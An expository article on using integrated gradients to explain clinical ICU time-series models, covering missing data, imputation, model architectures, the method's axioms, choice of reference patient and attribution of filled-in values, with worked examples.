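# Integrated gradients for clinical time-series models: what the attributions show and how they are checked

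## Hospital records as time series and the models that read them

Integrated gradients explains a neural network's prediction by giving each input a positive or negative share of it. Researchers first applied the method mostly to images, where the inputs are pixels. In 2019, researchers at Google adapted it to electronic health records, where the inputs are measurements such as heart rate or blood creatinine and the prediction is a risk, for example of dying in hospital. Unlike images, which have a value for every pixel, hospital records have large gaps because staff take most measurements only occasionally. These gaps affect both the models and any explanation of them.

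Take an invented but ordinary patient, a woman of 67 with pneumonia who has spent two days in an intensive care unit (ICU). At six-hour intervals her record looks like this:

| Hours since admission | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 | 30 | 36 | 42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate (beats/min) | 88 | 84 | 86 | 90 | 92 | 97 | 112 | 118 |
| Mean arterial pressure (mmHg) | 82 | 80 | 79 | 77 | 74 | 70 | 62 | 64 |
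| Creatinine (mg/dl) | 1.0 | | | | 1.1 | | 1.5 | |
| Lactate (mmol/l) | | | | | | | 3.9 | 2.8 |

Creatinine is a waste product that the kidneys clear, so a rising level suggests that the kidneys are failing. Lactate builds up when tissues get too little oxygen. Eleven of the sixteen laboratory cells are empty, and real tables are even emptier. Che, Purushotham and colleagues (2016), in *Recurrent Neural Networks for Multivariate Time Series with Missing Values*, extracted 99 variables from the first 48 hours of 19,714 admissions and found that the average variable was missing at 96% of time steps. In a collection of 4,000 ICU records with 33 variables, the average was 82%.

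Monitors record heart rate and blood pressure more or less continuously, but a lactate result needs a blood sample that someone has to order. Hardt, Rajkomar and colleagues point out in *Explaining an increase in predicted risk for clinical alerts* (2019) that a result often exists because a worried clinician asked for the test. In the table, the first lactate appears at hour 36, when the patient's pressure has dropped to 62. The creatinine values at hours 0 and 24 look routine. According to the review *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, hospitals usually collect blood in the early morning so that results are ready for ward rounds three or four hours later, and patients with acutely worrying signs get tests at other times. The extra creatinine at hour 36 is one of these unscheduled tests.

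The pattern of filled and empty cells therefore predicts outcomes by itself. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of 272 laboratory tests, whether the test was ordered was associated with three-year survival. For 118 of the 174 tests where they could compare the two, the timing of the order predicted survival better than the result did. Three-year survival was 85.4% for patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am and 91.4% for patients with an abnormally high count at 4 pm. Doctors rarely order that test at 4 am unless they think the patient is sick.

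### From the record to the input of a model

A neural network needs a number in every cell. The usual first step is to divide time into windows. *Modelling EHR timeseries by restricting feature interaction* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2019) uses 20-minute windows, averages repeated measurements within a window and skips windows with no measurements. *Chain-of-Influence* (2025) uses one-hour windows. Each variable then has up to three numbers per window.

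One of them is the standardised value, which is the measurement minus a typical value for the training patients, divided by their standard deviation. If the typical creatinine is 1.0 and the standard deviation is 0.8, the patient's 1.5 at hour 36 becomes 0.63. Zero therefore represents a typical value, which matters later when a method needs a neutral patient as its starting point.

Where a measurement is missing, the model's developers have to fill in a value, which is called imputation. Common rules give different values. For the missing creatinine at hour 30, carrying the last value forward gives 1.1, inserting the typical value gives 1.0, and drawing a straight line between hours 24 and 36 gives 1.3. Che and colleagues let the filled-in value move from the last measurement towards the average over time, at a rate the network learns separately for each variable. Lactate is harder to fill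 in because it has no measurement before hour 36. Zhang and colleagues copy the first result backwards in such cases, so the input would show a lactate of 3.9 from hour 0, although the blood was not drawn until hour 36. If a variable has no measurement at all, they enter zero. Straight lines and backward copies use later measurements, which is legitimate for a prediction at hour 48 but impossible for a model that must produce a score at hour 30, before those measurements exist.

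After imputation, a measured creatinine of 1.1 and a filled-in one are the same input to the network. The measurement indicator distinguishes them, because it is 1 if staff measured the variable in that window and 0 if they did not. Lipton, Kale and Wetzel (2016), in *Modeling Missing Data in Clinical Time Series with RNNs*, trained models on only these indicators from children's ICU records. For some diseases, the choice of tests was as predictive of the diagnosis as the results were.

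The third number, which some models omit, is the time since the last measurement. With values carried forward, the patient's creatinine enters as (0.13, 0, 6) at hour 30, meaning that it is slightly above typical, was not measured in that hour, and was last measured six hours earlier. At hour 36 it enters as (0.63, 1, 12), because Che and colleagues count the gap back to the previous measurement even when a new one has just arrived. With three numbers each, four variables over 48 hourly windows make 576 inputs, and a method that explains the prediction has to handle all of them, including the indicators.

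### What the models predict

The most common task is predicting death in hospital. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) follows typical rules by including only adults, each patient's first ICU stay, and stays of at least 48 hours. The model receives data from the first 48 hours and predicts whether the patient will die before leaving hospital. The 48-hour minimum excludes patients who died or left the ICU sooner, so the model never learns from the fastest deteriorations. Zhang and colleagues instead measure time from hospital admission. In their 46,120 records, 4,277 patients (9%) died.

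Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function over hours or days. Zhang and colleagues use two criteria from an international guideline: a rise in creatinine of at least 0.3 mg/dl within 48 hours, or urine output below 0.5 ml per kilogram per hour for six hours. The patient in the table meets the creatinine criterion at hour 36. Zhang and colleagues label patients positive only if the condition first develops after hour 48 of the stay, and label everyone else negative. Read literally, this rule makes the patient in the table a negative example, and a model trained on such labels could learn to lower its score when creatinine is already high.

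Predicting length of stay helps hospitals plan beds and staff. The model in *OC-Distill* (2026) sorts the remaining ICU stay into ten classes, while the one in *Multi-lingual Multi-institutional Electronic Health Record based Predictive Model* (2026) predicts only whether the remaining stay will exceed seven or fourteen days.

Some of these tasks need a single prediction at a fixed hour, while others need a score that the model updates during the stay. Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023), in *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, did both. Their models predicted death once per stay, after 24 hours, but predicted kidney injury and sepsis (organ failure caused by infection) every hour, each time for the next six hours. Yadav and Subbian (2025), in *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, used a score for circulatory failure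 in the next 12 hours that is updated every five minutes for up to seven days. They define circulatory failure as a lactate above 2 together with either a mean arterial pressure below 65 or a drug that supports the circulation. The woman with pneumonia meets this definition at hour 36. Their data covered about 34,000 ICU stays and some 16 million predictions, each of which could have its own explanation.

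### Recurrent networks and transformers

Integrated gradients uses gradients. A gradient is the rate at which the prediction changes when one input changes slightly. Software computes it by following the calculation backwards from the prediction to that input, multiplying the rates of change along the way.

A recurrent network processes the table one column at a time. It keeps a list of numbers, the hidden state $h_t$, and at each step computes a new state from the old one and the current column $x_t$. The prediction $p$ comes from the last state $h_T$. An early measurement can affect the prediction only through all the states in between, so its gradient is a long product:

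$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_t}=\frac{\partial p}{\partial h_T}\cdot\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial h_{T-1}}\cdots\frac{\partial h_{t+1}}{\partial h_t}\cdot\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}$$

With 48 hourly columns, the creatinine at hour 0 is 47 links from the final state. Multiplying the gradient by 0.9 at every link would leave less than 1% of it, while multiplying by 1.1 would make it almost 90 times larger. Hardt and colleagues derive this behaviour for a simple linear model and note that it pushes explanations towards either very old or very recent inputs. Two widely used designs, the long short-term memory network (LSTM) and the gated recurrent unit (GRU), reduce the problem with gates. In a GRU the new state is a mixture, $h_t=(1-z_t)\,h_{t-1}+z_t\,\tilde h_t$, where $\tilde h_t$ is a candidate state computed from the current column and the gate $z_t$ lies between 0 and 1. When $z_t$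 is near 0, the old state and the gradient pass through almost unchanged.

A transformer lets every column draw directly on the others instead of passing information along a chain of states. It turns each column, with a marker of its place in time, into a vector. It then computes a score for each pair of columns, converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and replaces each column's vector with the weighted sum of all the vectors. It repeats this over several layers. The gradient from the prediction therefore takes no more steps to reach hour 0 than hour 47. It passes through both the vectors and the weights, because a different lactate changes how much weight its column receives, so the attention weights are not themselves gradients. In a model that updates its prediction over time, a column must not draw on later ones. Yadav and Subbian set the attention scores for future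 columns to minus infinity, which makes their weights exactly zero. The gradient of the prediction at hour 30 with respect to a lactate at hour 36 is then also zero.

### The databases and the usual measure of success

Nearly all published work in this area uses a handful of ICU databases, which researchers can obtain after completing a training course and signing a data use agreement.

| Database | Source | Years | Size |
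|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | one Boston hospital | 2001–2012 | over 60,000 ICU admissions |
| MIMIC-IV (version 3.1) | the same hospital | 2008–2022 | 94,458 ICU stays, 65,366 patients |
| eICU | 208 US hospitals | 2014–2015 | 200,859 unit stays, 139,367 patients |
| HiRID | one hospital in Bern, Switzerland | 2008–2016 | almost 34,000 admissions |

The figures for MIMIC-IV come from *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024), and those for eICU from *The eICU Collaborative Research Database* (Pollard, Johnson and colleagues, 2018). Nurses' charting in eICU is usually hourly, while HiRID has most bedside values every two minutes (*HiRID, a high time-resolution ICU dataset*; Faltys, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021).

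The two MIMIC databases overlap in time and place, so testing a model on MIMIC-IV after training it on MIMIC-III needs care. In *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, Pike (2026) kept only MIMIC-IV stays from 2013 onwards to avoid the overlap. MIMIC-III also mixes two recording systems, CareVue and MetaVision, which store the same quantity under different codes. The hundred inputs that Zhang and colleagues used include heart rate twice, once for each system. One of the two is normally empty for any given patient, so the measurement indicators show which system the hospital was using. The inputs also include the alarm limits that staff set on the monitors.

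Studies usually report a model's performance as the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to one who did not. If two patients who died have scores of 0.7 and 0.3, and two who survived have 0.4 and 0.1, the model orders three of the four pairs correctly and its AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5. AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients, so doubling every risk would not change it. It can also make a model look better than it is when the outcome is rare. One of Yadav and Subbian's models reached 0.90 on circulatory failure, where fewer than 5% of the test predictions were positive, but the area under its precision-recall curve, which reflects how many of its alarms are true, was only 0.35.

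By this measure, the extra inputs gave small, uneven gains. On MIMIC-III, Che and colleagues' GRU for predicting death scored 0.819 when they filled missing values with averages and 0.838 when they added indicators and time gaps. The same addition did not improve the score on the smaller set of 4,000 records. Zhang and colleagues' model scored 0.867 in full, 0.858 without indicators, and 0.849 with indicators but with the median in place of interpolation, so the choice of imputation mattered more for their model.

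Hospitals differ in when they test, so the indicators can become a liability when a model moves to another hospital. Pike trained models on MIMIC-III patients with three nested sets of inputs: the latest values, then also summaries of how values had changed over 48 hours, then also the timing and frequency of measurement. On later patients from the same hospital, the AUROC rose from 0.849 to 0.870 to 0.876. On eICU, it rose from 0.790 to 0.819 with the summaries, but was 0.818 after adding measurement patterns. When Pike trained on the many hospitals in eICU, measurement patterns improved predictions for the MIMIC-III patients in Boston. Rockenschaub and colleagues used MIMIC-IV, eICU, HiRID and a Dutch database. Their kidney injury model trained on the Dutch data lost about 0.2 of AUROC when they applied it to eICU.

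### Attribution maps and their users

An AUROC is a single number for a whole population and doesn't explain why the model gave one patient a high score. An attribution is the signed share of a prediction that an explanation method assigns to one input, here one variable at one time. The attribution map is the grid of these shares for one patient and one prediction, with the same rows and columns as the patient's table. For the woman with pneumonia, a map of her risk of death might show +0.07 for lactate at hour 36, +0.04 for blood pressure at the same hour and −0.01 for heart rate at hour 6. Integrated gradients computes these shares by averaging gradients along a path from a reference input to the real one. With 231 variables and 2,016 five-minute steps, a map for one of Yadav and Subbian's patients has 465,696 cells.

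Clinicians want to see only a few of the attributions. Hardt and colleagues imagine a doctor who receives an alert because a patient's risk of death has risen by at least half and now exceeds 0.2. The record may have dozens or hundreds of new entries since the doctor last saw the patient, many of them abnormal for unrelated reasons, and a few well-chosen ones would help the doctor decide how urgent the alert is. A developer looks for mistakes, and may be more interested in a large attribution on an alarm limit or a duplicated heart rate row than in an expected one on lactate. An auditor judging whether a hospital elsewhere should adopt a model trained in Boston needs to know how much of the model's score comes from the patient's physiology and how much from Boston's test-ordering habits.

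## How integrated gradients divides a prediction among its inputs

The simplest explanation of a prediction is its gradient at the patient's own values, which measures how much the predicted risk would change with a small change in an input such as lactate. The gradient can miss an important input when the model's response levels off, a problem researchers call saturation. Suppose a risk score rises one for one with standardised lactate up to 1 and stays flat above that. A patient with a standardised lactate of 2 has a score of 1, entirely because of lactate. But a slightly higher or lower lactate would not change the score, so the gradient is zero and a map of gradients shows nothing for lactate. Multiplying the gradient by the input, a common shortcut, also gives zero (2 × 0).

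Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) use the same curve in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* to show why they introduced integrated gradients. With a reference lactate of 0 and a patient value of 2, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives lactate an attribution of 1, equal to the whole rise in the score.

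For a model $F$ with many inputs, let $x$ be the patient's record and $x'$ the reference input. The attribution of input $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, all inputs move together in a straight line from the reference input to the real record; $\alpha$ is unrelated to clock time. If a typical mean arterial pressure is 80 and a typical lactate is 1.5, then at $\alpha=0.5$ the woman with pneumonia has a pressure of 71 at hour 36 instead of 62, and a lactate of 2.7 instead of 3.9. Every other value in her 48-hour record is also halfway between typical and real.

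The attributions add up to the difference between two predictions, a property called completeness. To see why, let $g(\alpha)$ be the prediction at point $\alpha$ on the path. By the chain rule, its slope is the sum over all inputs of distance times gradient:

$$g'(\alpha)=\sum_i (x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}$$

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives $g(1)-g(0)$, which is $F(x)-F(x')$. Integrating the right side gives the sum of the attributions. If the model predicts a risk of 0.03 for the reference input and 0.41 for the patient, the attributions add up to 0.38.

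### Replacing the integral with a sum

For most networks the integral has no convenient exact solution, so software averages the gradient at a limited number of points. Zhang and colleagues use 50 evenly spaced ones, and Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, used the same number seven years later. With a reference of zero the formula becomes

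$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)\approx\frac{x_i}{50}\sum_{k=1}^{50}\frac{\partial F(kx/50)}{\partial x_i}$$

For a lactate of 2, the points are 0.04, 0.08 and so on up to 2. The gradient is 1 at the first 24. The 25th point is exactly 1, at the corner of the curve, where the slope is undefined and software normally uses 0. The other points lie on the flat part. The attribution is therefore 2/50 × 24 = 0.96. The missing 0.04 is an approximation error, which the user can detect by checking completeness, because the score rose by 1 and the attributions add up to only 0.96.

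The same sum gives 0.90 with 20 steps and 0.993 with 300. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the result within 5%, although they needed 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. They advise developers to compare the total with the difference in predictions and to add steps if the two disagree. The result also depends on where the steps fall, and taking the gradient in the middle of each of the 50 intervals would give exactly 1 here. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) derives an error bound that grows with the rate at which the gradient changes and with the square of the gap between steps, and positions the steps to keep that bound small.

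Attributions can add up to the correct total even when some of them are inaccurate. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the completeness gap equals the sum of the numerical integration errors for all inputs. Errors of opposite sign can therefore cancel. Suppose the score also fell one for one as a second variable rose to 1, then stayed flat, and the patient were at 2 on that variable too. The 50-step sum would give attributions of 0.96 and −0.96, which add up to the correct total of zero although each is off by 0.04.

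A more demanding check is to increase the number of steps and see whether individual attributions change. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) reports such a check for a related method, which divides an image model's output among the routes through the network. With eight steps, the fewest tested, the completeness error was already below 1% of the change in output. At 64 steps, the most important routes overlapped by more than 90% with those at 512 steps for the vast majority of 1,012 images. Each extra step requires another gradient calculation, so explaining all 16 million of Yadav and Subbian's circulatory failure predictions with 50 steps would take 800 million gradient calculations.

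### The axioms

An attribution map may look wrong because of the model, the attribution method, or the altered inputs used to test it. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an experiment that would separate these causes. Instead, they listed properties that any attribution method should have, which they called axioms, and built a method that has them.

The sensitivity axiom requires that if the patient and the reference input differ in only one input and their predictions differ, that input receives a non-zero attribution. Plain gradients fail this requirement, as the lactate example shows. A companion axiom requires a zero attribution for any input the model ignores.

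Implementation invariance requires identical attributions for two networks that give the same output for every possible input, even if they differ internally. Training can produce different weights that compute the same function, and attributions that varied with those weights would partly reflect chance differences in training. The axiom doesn't cover two mortality models that merely perform equally well, because they can still give different outputs for many inputs.

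Because of completeness, the attributions sum to the change in the prediction from the baseline, so a value of 0.07 on lactate is part of a known total. Plain gradients do not satisfy completeness. Gradient times input satisfies it only for linear models, according to Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. Sundararajan and colleagues treated completeness as a stronger form of sensitivity. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) points out that completeness does not imply sensitivity for attribution methods in general, since a complete method could assign the whole change to an input that equals its baseline value. Integrated gradients cannot do this, because the factor $x_i-x'_i$ is zero for such an input.

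Symmetry requires that two inputs the model treats interchangeably get the same attribution if they have the same value in the patient and the same value in the reference input. This rules out moving the inputs one after the other. For example, if $F=x_1x_2$, with both inputs at 1 and a reference of 0, moving $x_1$ first changes nothing because $x_2$ is still 0, and $x_2$ then receives the entire rise of 1. The straight path moves both inputs together, so each receives 0.5.

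The 2017 paper also claimed that integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies its axioms. The claim relied on a theorem from economics about dividing the cost of a joint project, which assumes that a larger demand never lowers the cost. Predicted risk can fall when an input rises, and Lundstrom and colleagues showed that the claim is false in that setting, because methods that use paths that double back satisfy the same axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, then proved corrected versions. One of them adds to symmetry the requirement that attributions stay the same when an input changes units, which matters for laboratory values. A creatinine rise of 0.3 mg/dl is 26.5 µmol/l, so converting the input makes its gradient about 88 times smaller and its distance from the reference about 88 times larger,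 and the product doesn't change. A nonlinear transformation, such as taking the logarithm of lactate, bends the path and can change the attributions.

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) argues that completeness and sensitivity are too restrictive and that adding or adjusting axioms tends to produce contradictions. It keeps only linearity, under which the attributions for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of the individual models' attributions.

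### What the axioms do not guarantee

For $F=x_1x_2$ at the point (2, 3), with a reference of (0, 0), the gradient for $x_1$ is the value of $x_2$, which rises from 0 to 3 along the path and averages 1.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives 3. The gradient for $x_2$ averages 1, and multiplying by the distance of 3 also gives 3. Integrated gradients therefore splits the prediction of 6 equally. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that a product is split in proportion to its exponents whatever the input values, so $x_1^2x_2$ at the same point would give 8 and 4.

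The additive model $1.5x_1+x_2$ also predicts 6 at (2, 3), and its attributions are also 3 and 3. But returning $x_1$ to zero removes the whole prediction of the product model and only half that of the additive model. If $x_1$ were lactate and $x_2$ a fall in blood pressure, nobody could tell from the attributions whether the model reacts to each sign alone or only to the two together. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address interactions. Sarpong and Commey describe an extension that integrates second derivatives and gives an attribution to every pair of inputs, but the 576 inputs of four variables over 48 hours would form 165,600 pairs.

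A positive attribution also doesn't mean that raising the input would raise the prediction. Suppose a score follows the curve $x(3-x)$ and the patient is at 2. The score rises from 0 at the baseline to 2 at the patient, so the attribution is +2, but the gradient at the patient is −1. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this: for any method that is complete and linear, they could construct a model with any chosen attribution and any chosen behaviour near the patient. The attribution alone therefore doesn't guarantee a better-than-random guess about the effect of a small change.

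This is a worst-case result about all the models that a network could represent, and it does not apply to linear models. Trained networks might behave better, so the researchers also tested ten networks on each of eight datasets. Integrated gradients came close to random guessing there too, and on simple tabular data the plain gradient could do better. A developer can find out what the model would predict with a lactate of 1.5 by entering 1.5 and running it again. But predicting what would happen to the patient if treatment lowered her lactate requires assumptions about causes, whichever attribution method is used.

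### From pixels to a grid of variables and times

Sundararajan and colleagues used a black image as the reference for their image models. A black image clearly contains no object, and the network gives it a score near zero. In a hospital record, however, a mean arterial pressure of 0 means a cardiac arrest or a disconnected sensor, and a path from 0 to 62 would pass through pressures that hardly any patient in the training data had. Several other references are possible. When Zhang and colleagues adapted the method, they started from a patient with the same measurement times whose values were all at the population median, which standardisation turns into zero.

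Because the formula multiplies by the distance from the reference, a measurement at the typical value always receives zero attribution. The creatinine of 1.0 at hour 0 therefore gets none, even if the model uses a normal creatinine to predict lower risk. Similarly, in an image with a black reference, a blackbird's black feathers get no attribution, although the network may use them to recognise the bird.

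Neighbouring pixels measure the same thing in the same units and usually belong to the same object, so a viewer can make out a shape in an image map even when single pixels are noisy. In a clinical grid, the cell to the right is the same variable an hour later, but the cell below is a different variable, and the order of the rows is arbitrary. The 100 inputs used by Zhang and colleagues have units that include beats per minute, millimetres of mercury, millilitres of urine and kilograms of body weight. Image networks usually slide the same filters across the whole picture, but because clinical variables differ, Rocheteau, Liò and Hyland (2021) gave each one its own filters over time in *Temporal Pointwise Convolutional Networks for Length of Stay Prediction*.

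The attributions share a unit, because a gradient in risk per mmHg multiplied by a distance in mmHg is a risk, and the same holds for creatinine in mg/dl. Users can therefore compare the attributions of cells from different rows and add them up. Sometimes they need to add them. If a developer carries values forward, the creatinine of 1.5 from hour 36 fills twelve hourly columns up to hour 47, and the attribution of a single blood sample may be spread over twelve cells that each look unimportant.

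### Linear scores, probabilities and log-odds

If the score is a weighted sum, $F=b+\sum_i w_ix_i$, the gradient for each input is its coefficient everywhere on the path. The average is then also the coefficient, and

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=w_i\,(x_i-x'_i)$$

If the score rises by 0.8 for each unit of standardised lactate and the patient's value is 2.5, lactate's attribution is 2.0 relative to a baseline of 0. Because the gradient is constant, a single integration step computes this exactly.

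Most clinical networks calculate a score, the log-odds $z=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and then convert it into the predicted risk $p$ with the sigmoid function $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Either $z$ or $p$ can serve as $F$. Zhang and colleagues attribute the probability, while *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026) attributes the log-odds.

Suppose the log-odds are a weighted sum of the inputs and equal −3 for the reference patient, which is a risk of 0.047. In the current patient, lactate adds 2 and blood pressure adds 1, so the log-odds are 0 and the risk is 0.5. Attributing the log-odds gives 2 to lactate and 1 to blood pressure. Attributing the probability divides the rise of 0.453 in the same proportion, into 0.302 and 0.151, because at every point on the path the gradient of the probability for each input is its coefficient multiplied by the same factor, $p(1-p)$. If other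 abnormal results add 5 more to the log-odds, the risk reaches 0.993. Lactate still gets 2 on the log-odds scale, but its attribution on the probability scale drops to 0.236.

In a neural network the log-odds are not a weighted sum of the inputs, and the choice of scale can change the attributions much more. Suppose the reference patient has log-odds of −6. A rise in lactate adds 4 over the first standard deviation and nothing after that, while a fall in blood pressure adds nothing over the first standard deviation and 4 over the second. The patient being explained is two standard deviations from typical on both. On the straight path between the two patients, lactate has its effect in the first half and blood pressure in the second, and each gets 4 on the log-odds scale. The probability rises from 0.002 to 0.119 in the first half and then to 0.881, so on the probability scale lactate gets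 0.117 and blood pressure 0.762. A clinician asking how many percentage points of risk come from each sign may prefer probabilities, but log-odds are fairer to an input whose effect comes early on the path.

### SHAP, DeepLIFT and occlusion

SHAP switches inputs from their reference values to the patient's values one at a time and averages the change in the prediction each input causes over every possible order. The number of combinations doubles with each added input, so software has to sample them for large records.

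DeepLIFT compares each unit's activity with its activity on the reference input and passes these differences back to the inputs, layer by layer. It needs only one backward pass, but it violates implementation invariance.

Occlusion replaces one input, or a block of them, with the reference value and records how far the prediction falls. These drops need not add up to any particular total.

The table shows several methods applied to the lactate curve, the product, and the smaller of two numbers, a function that Sundararajan and colleagues use to compare integrated gradients with SHAP. The reference is always zero.

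| Method | Lactate at 2 | $x_1x_2$ at (2, 3) | $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 3 and 2 | 1 and 0 |
| Gradient × input | 0 | 6 and 6 | 1 and 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 3 and 3 | 1 and 0 |
| SHAP | 1 | 3 and 3 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Occlusion | 1 | 6 and 6 | 1 and 1 |

In the last column, integrated gradients gives everything to the smaller number, because the smaller number limits the result all along the path. SHAP divides the result equally, because neither number alone raises it. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between the two methods somewhat subjective. For some functions, a tiny change in the input can cause a large change in the attributions, a weakness that Lundstrom and colleagues analyse. Here, integrated gradients assigns the whole result to $x_1$ at (1, 1.01) and to $x_2$ at (1.01, 1). If a model relied on the lower of two blood pressure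 readings, one from an arterial line and one from a cuff, its entire attribution could switch from one row of the map to the other when the readings differed by 1 mmHg.

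## Choosing the reference patient and the path

Integrated gradients compares the patient with a reference input, which most papers call the baseline, so the attribution depends on the reference. Suppose a model's log-odds of death fall by 0.02 for every mmHg of mean arterial pressure, and the patient's pressure is 65. If the reference pressure is 78, the median of the training patients, the attribution is −0.02 × (65 − 78) = +0.26, so the low pressure raises the predicted risk. If the reference is 65, the threshold in Yadav and Subbian's definition of circulatory failure, the attribution is 0. If the reference is 0 mmHg, the attribution is −1.3, and the same pressure looks strongly protective because the comparison is with a patient who has no circulation.

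All three numbers satisfy completeness, because each equals the difference between the model's output for the patient and its output for the reference, so completeness can't be used to decide which is right. Each number compares the patient with a different reference, and the choice of reference can also change which input looks most important. In the table, the same invented patient has a lactate of 2.8 mmol/l, and the model's weight for lactate is 0.2 per mmol/l.

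| Reference | Reference pressure | Reference lactate | Attribution of pressure | Attribution of lactate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of training patients | 78 | 1.5 | +0.26 | +0.26 |
| Mean of training patients | 79 | 3.0 | +0.28 | −0.04 |
| Limit of the normal range | 70 | 2.0 | +0.10 | +0.16 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | −1.30 | +0.56 |

A few very sick patients have very high lactate values, which pull the mean far above the median. For example, results of 1.0, 1.2, 1.5, 1.8 and 9.5 have a median of 1.5 and a mean of 3.0. If the reference patient has the mean lactate, a value just below 3.0 slightly lowers the predicted risk relative to the reference, even though it would worry most clinicians.

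In a paper, "zero reference" can mean two of these rows. An input of zero is a pressure of 78 if the developers standardised the data around the median, and a pressure of 0 if they left the data in physical units.

### The median patient with the same test times

Zhang and colleagues used a reference patient with median values and tests at the same times as the real patient. For the woman with pneumonia, the reference patient has lactate results at hours 36 and 42, as she does, but both are 1.5. The reference patient's heart rate, pressure and creatinine also stay at their medians for the full 48 hours.

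Standardisation turns these medians into zero, so the 50-step sum scales all the standardised values from zero together. The woman's lactate at hour 36 rises from 1.5 to 3.9 in steps of 0.048, and her pressure at the same hour falls from 78 to 62 in steps of 0.32.

The resulting map shows which results raised or lowered the risk, given that staff ordered these tests at these times. It can't show whether the decision to order a test affected the risk. The measurement indicator for lactate at hour 36 is 1 in both the patient and the reference, so its distance, and therefore its attribution, is zero, however strongly the model responds to it. The same is true of every indicator and every time gap.

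Zhang and colleagues' own experiment suggests that the indicators mattered, since the AUROC fell from 0.8665 to 0.8576 when they retrained the model without them. Each figure is the mean of five runs with a standard deviation of 0.0020, so the drop is larger than chance variation between runs. It is still small, though, and the area under the precision-recall curve hardly changed (0.4225 to 0.4215).

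This drop doesn't measure how much the original model relied on its indicators, because a retrained network can recover part of the same information from the rest of its input. For example, a perfectly straight line between two creatinine values shows that nobody took a sample in between. In other tasks, the pattern of testing can carry far more of the signal. *Conditional Generation of Medical Time Series for Extrapolation to Underrepresented Populations* (2022) trained a classifier for ventilation on MIMIC-III twice, once with values and indicators and once with indicators alone, and the second scored only marginally lower. A map made with the median patient as the reference would show none of the indicators' influence on such a model.

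That influence ends up in the prediction for the reference. Suppose the model gives a risk of 0.03 to a median patient with routine tests, 0.08 to a median patient with the woman's test times, and 0.41 to the woman herself. With Zhang and colleagues' reference, the attributions add up to 0.33 (0.41 − 0.08). The other 0.05, which the model added because someone ordered a lactate and an extra creatinine, is missing from the map. A developer can at least detect it by reporting the reference patient's prediction next to the map.

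The formula that Zhang and colleagues printed is less clear than their description. It multiplies the whole input $x$ by $k/50$, and they had earlier defined $x$ as the values, the indicators and, optionally, the time gaps. Read literally, the formula scales the indicators too, so the indicator for each measured test would be 0.5 halfway along the path, and the reference patient would have no measurements. This contradicts their statement that the reference patient has the same measurements at the same times. The model would also never have seen such an input in training, because they skip any window without measurements. They probably meant that only the values change and the indicators stay fixed, since next to the formula they describe the prediction as a function of the laboratory values.

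Anyone who programs the method from the formula alone could get a different attribution map. For example, a model might output the value times the indicator, so that a result counts only if staff measured it. For a standardised value of 2 and an indicator of 1, the output is 2. If the indicator stays fixed along the path, the value receives an attribution of 2. If both move together, the value and the indicator receive 1 each. The attributions sum to 2 in both cases, but moving both shifts half of the credit from the lactate result to the fact that someone ordered the test.

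### Filled-in values and the decision to test

Nobody measured the woman's creatinine at hour 30, but linear interpolation gives the network a value of 1.3 for that hour. Because 1.3 differs from the median, the cell receives an attribution, and the map shows this unmeasured value as important.

One remedy is to hide the attributions of all unmeasured cells. Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, do this for every method they compare, because changing an unmeasured cell has no effect on their models. In a model that reads filled-in values, those values do affect the prediction. If their attributions were hidden, the rest would no longer sum to the difference between the model's outputs for the patient and the reference.

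A better remedy for such models is to pass each filled-in value's attribution back to the measurements used to compute it. The interpolated value at hour 30 is half of the value at hour 24 plus half of the value at hour 36. In standardised units (median 1.0, standard deviation 0.8), these halves are 0.0625 and 0.3125, a ratio of one to five. If the cell at hour 30 has an attribution of 0.012, then 0.002 belongs to the hour 24 sample and 0.010 to the hour 36 sample. The total doesn't change, so the map stays complete. If the developers carried the last value forward, each filled-in cell's attribution goes entirely to that last sample. Passing attribution back is exact whenever the filled-in value is a weighted sum of measurements and the reference is zero. It also works for the backward copies of the first lactate, whose attribution at hours 0 to 35 belongs to the blood drawn at hour 36.

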